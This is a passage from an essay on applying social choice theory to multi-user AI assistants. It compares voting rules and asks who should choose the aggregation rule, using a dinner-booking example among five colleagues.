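*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives input to AI systems, what kind of feedback they give, and how to combine it. The paper is about training models, but the assistant planning the dinner also has to decide whether a colleague who might not come gets a say, and whether to ask for rankings or ratings.

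A designer can use the theory to see what each rule gives up, which is better than adopting a rule without noticing, as developers did with the Borda rule in reward learning. But the theory doesn't determine which sacrifice to accept, and experts prefer different rules from the public. In an informal vote that Ambuehl and Bernheim cite, 22 specialists considered 18 rules. Approval voting, in which people mark every option they find acceptable, came first, and instant runoff came second. But the specialists judged whole procedures, including how well they withstand strategic voters, while the Zurich planners judged only outcomes.

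*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the voters' rankings to choose the rule. The method splits the voters at random into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both, and measures how much the two resulting orders differ. It picks the rule with the smallest average difference across all possible splits. On this view, a good rule should give similar results when the process is repeated with similar voters. Fixing the method also makes it harder for a powerful person to change the rule to suit themselves.

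The method can't settle the five colleagues' dispute. There are three pairs of venues, and a pair counts as one disagreement if the two groups order it differently and as half if either group has a tie. Across the 32 possible splits, the Borda rule averages 2.06 disagreements. Plurality and antiplurality both average 1.06, but plurality selects C and antiplurality selects B. Their averages are equal because the two camps' rankings are exact opposites, which makes a middle score of s always as consistent as one of 1 − s. The method is better suited to large sets of rankings, such as those in peer review, though even there people might want more from a rule than consistency.

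#### Developer, operator or users?

Leaving the rule unspecified doesn't make an agent neutral. Yang and colleagues warn that a model without an explicit rule for resolving conflicts may favor whoever writes most assertively or whose role is mentioned most often. Many groups will also never choose a rule, so developers need to supply a default. If that default will affect millions of people, a developer could convene a citizens' assembly, as the kidney study suggests, in which a selected group deliberates and tries to agree on a policy.

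Operators, such as employers, have a fair claim to set budgets and protect confidential data. Some recent designs give rank in the organization much more influence than that. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, a chief executive's instruction overrides an engineer's conflicting request. *Harness-MU* (2026), a system for agents with several users, gives precedence to the core goals of those with the most authority. This makes sense for a spending freeze. But if one of the two colleagues who favor A were the manager, an assistant that applied the same rule to the dinner would book A, which the other three rank last. Yang and colleagues themselves weight everyone equally when scheduling meetings, apart from making sure that required attendees can come.

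When a decision mainly affects the users, they have the best claim to pick the rule, but they should pick it before anyone sees the rankings. At that point the colleagues don't know who will be in the minority, so they are in something like Rawls's original position. Once they have seen the rankings, choosing between majority rule and s = 0.7 means choosing between C and B, and the three who want C have a reason to prefer majority rule.

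When the assistant starts working for the group, it could ask the colleagues once whether it should book the majority's favorite or lean toward venues that nobody ranks last. A majority vote is hard to object to when there are only two rules to choose from, so the group doesn't need another rule for making that choice. The developer still decides which two rules to offer, but could limit that power by letting the colleagues propose others and vote again before a later dinner.
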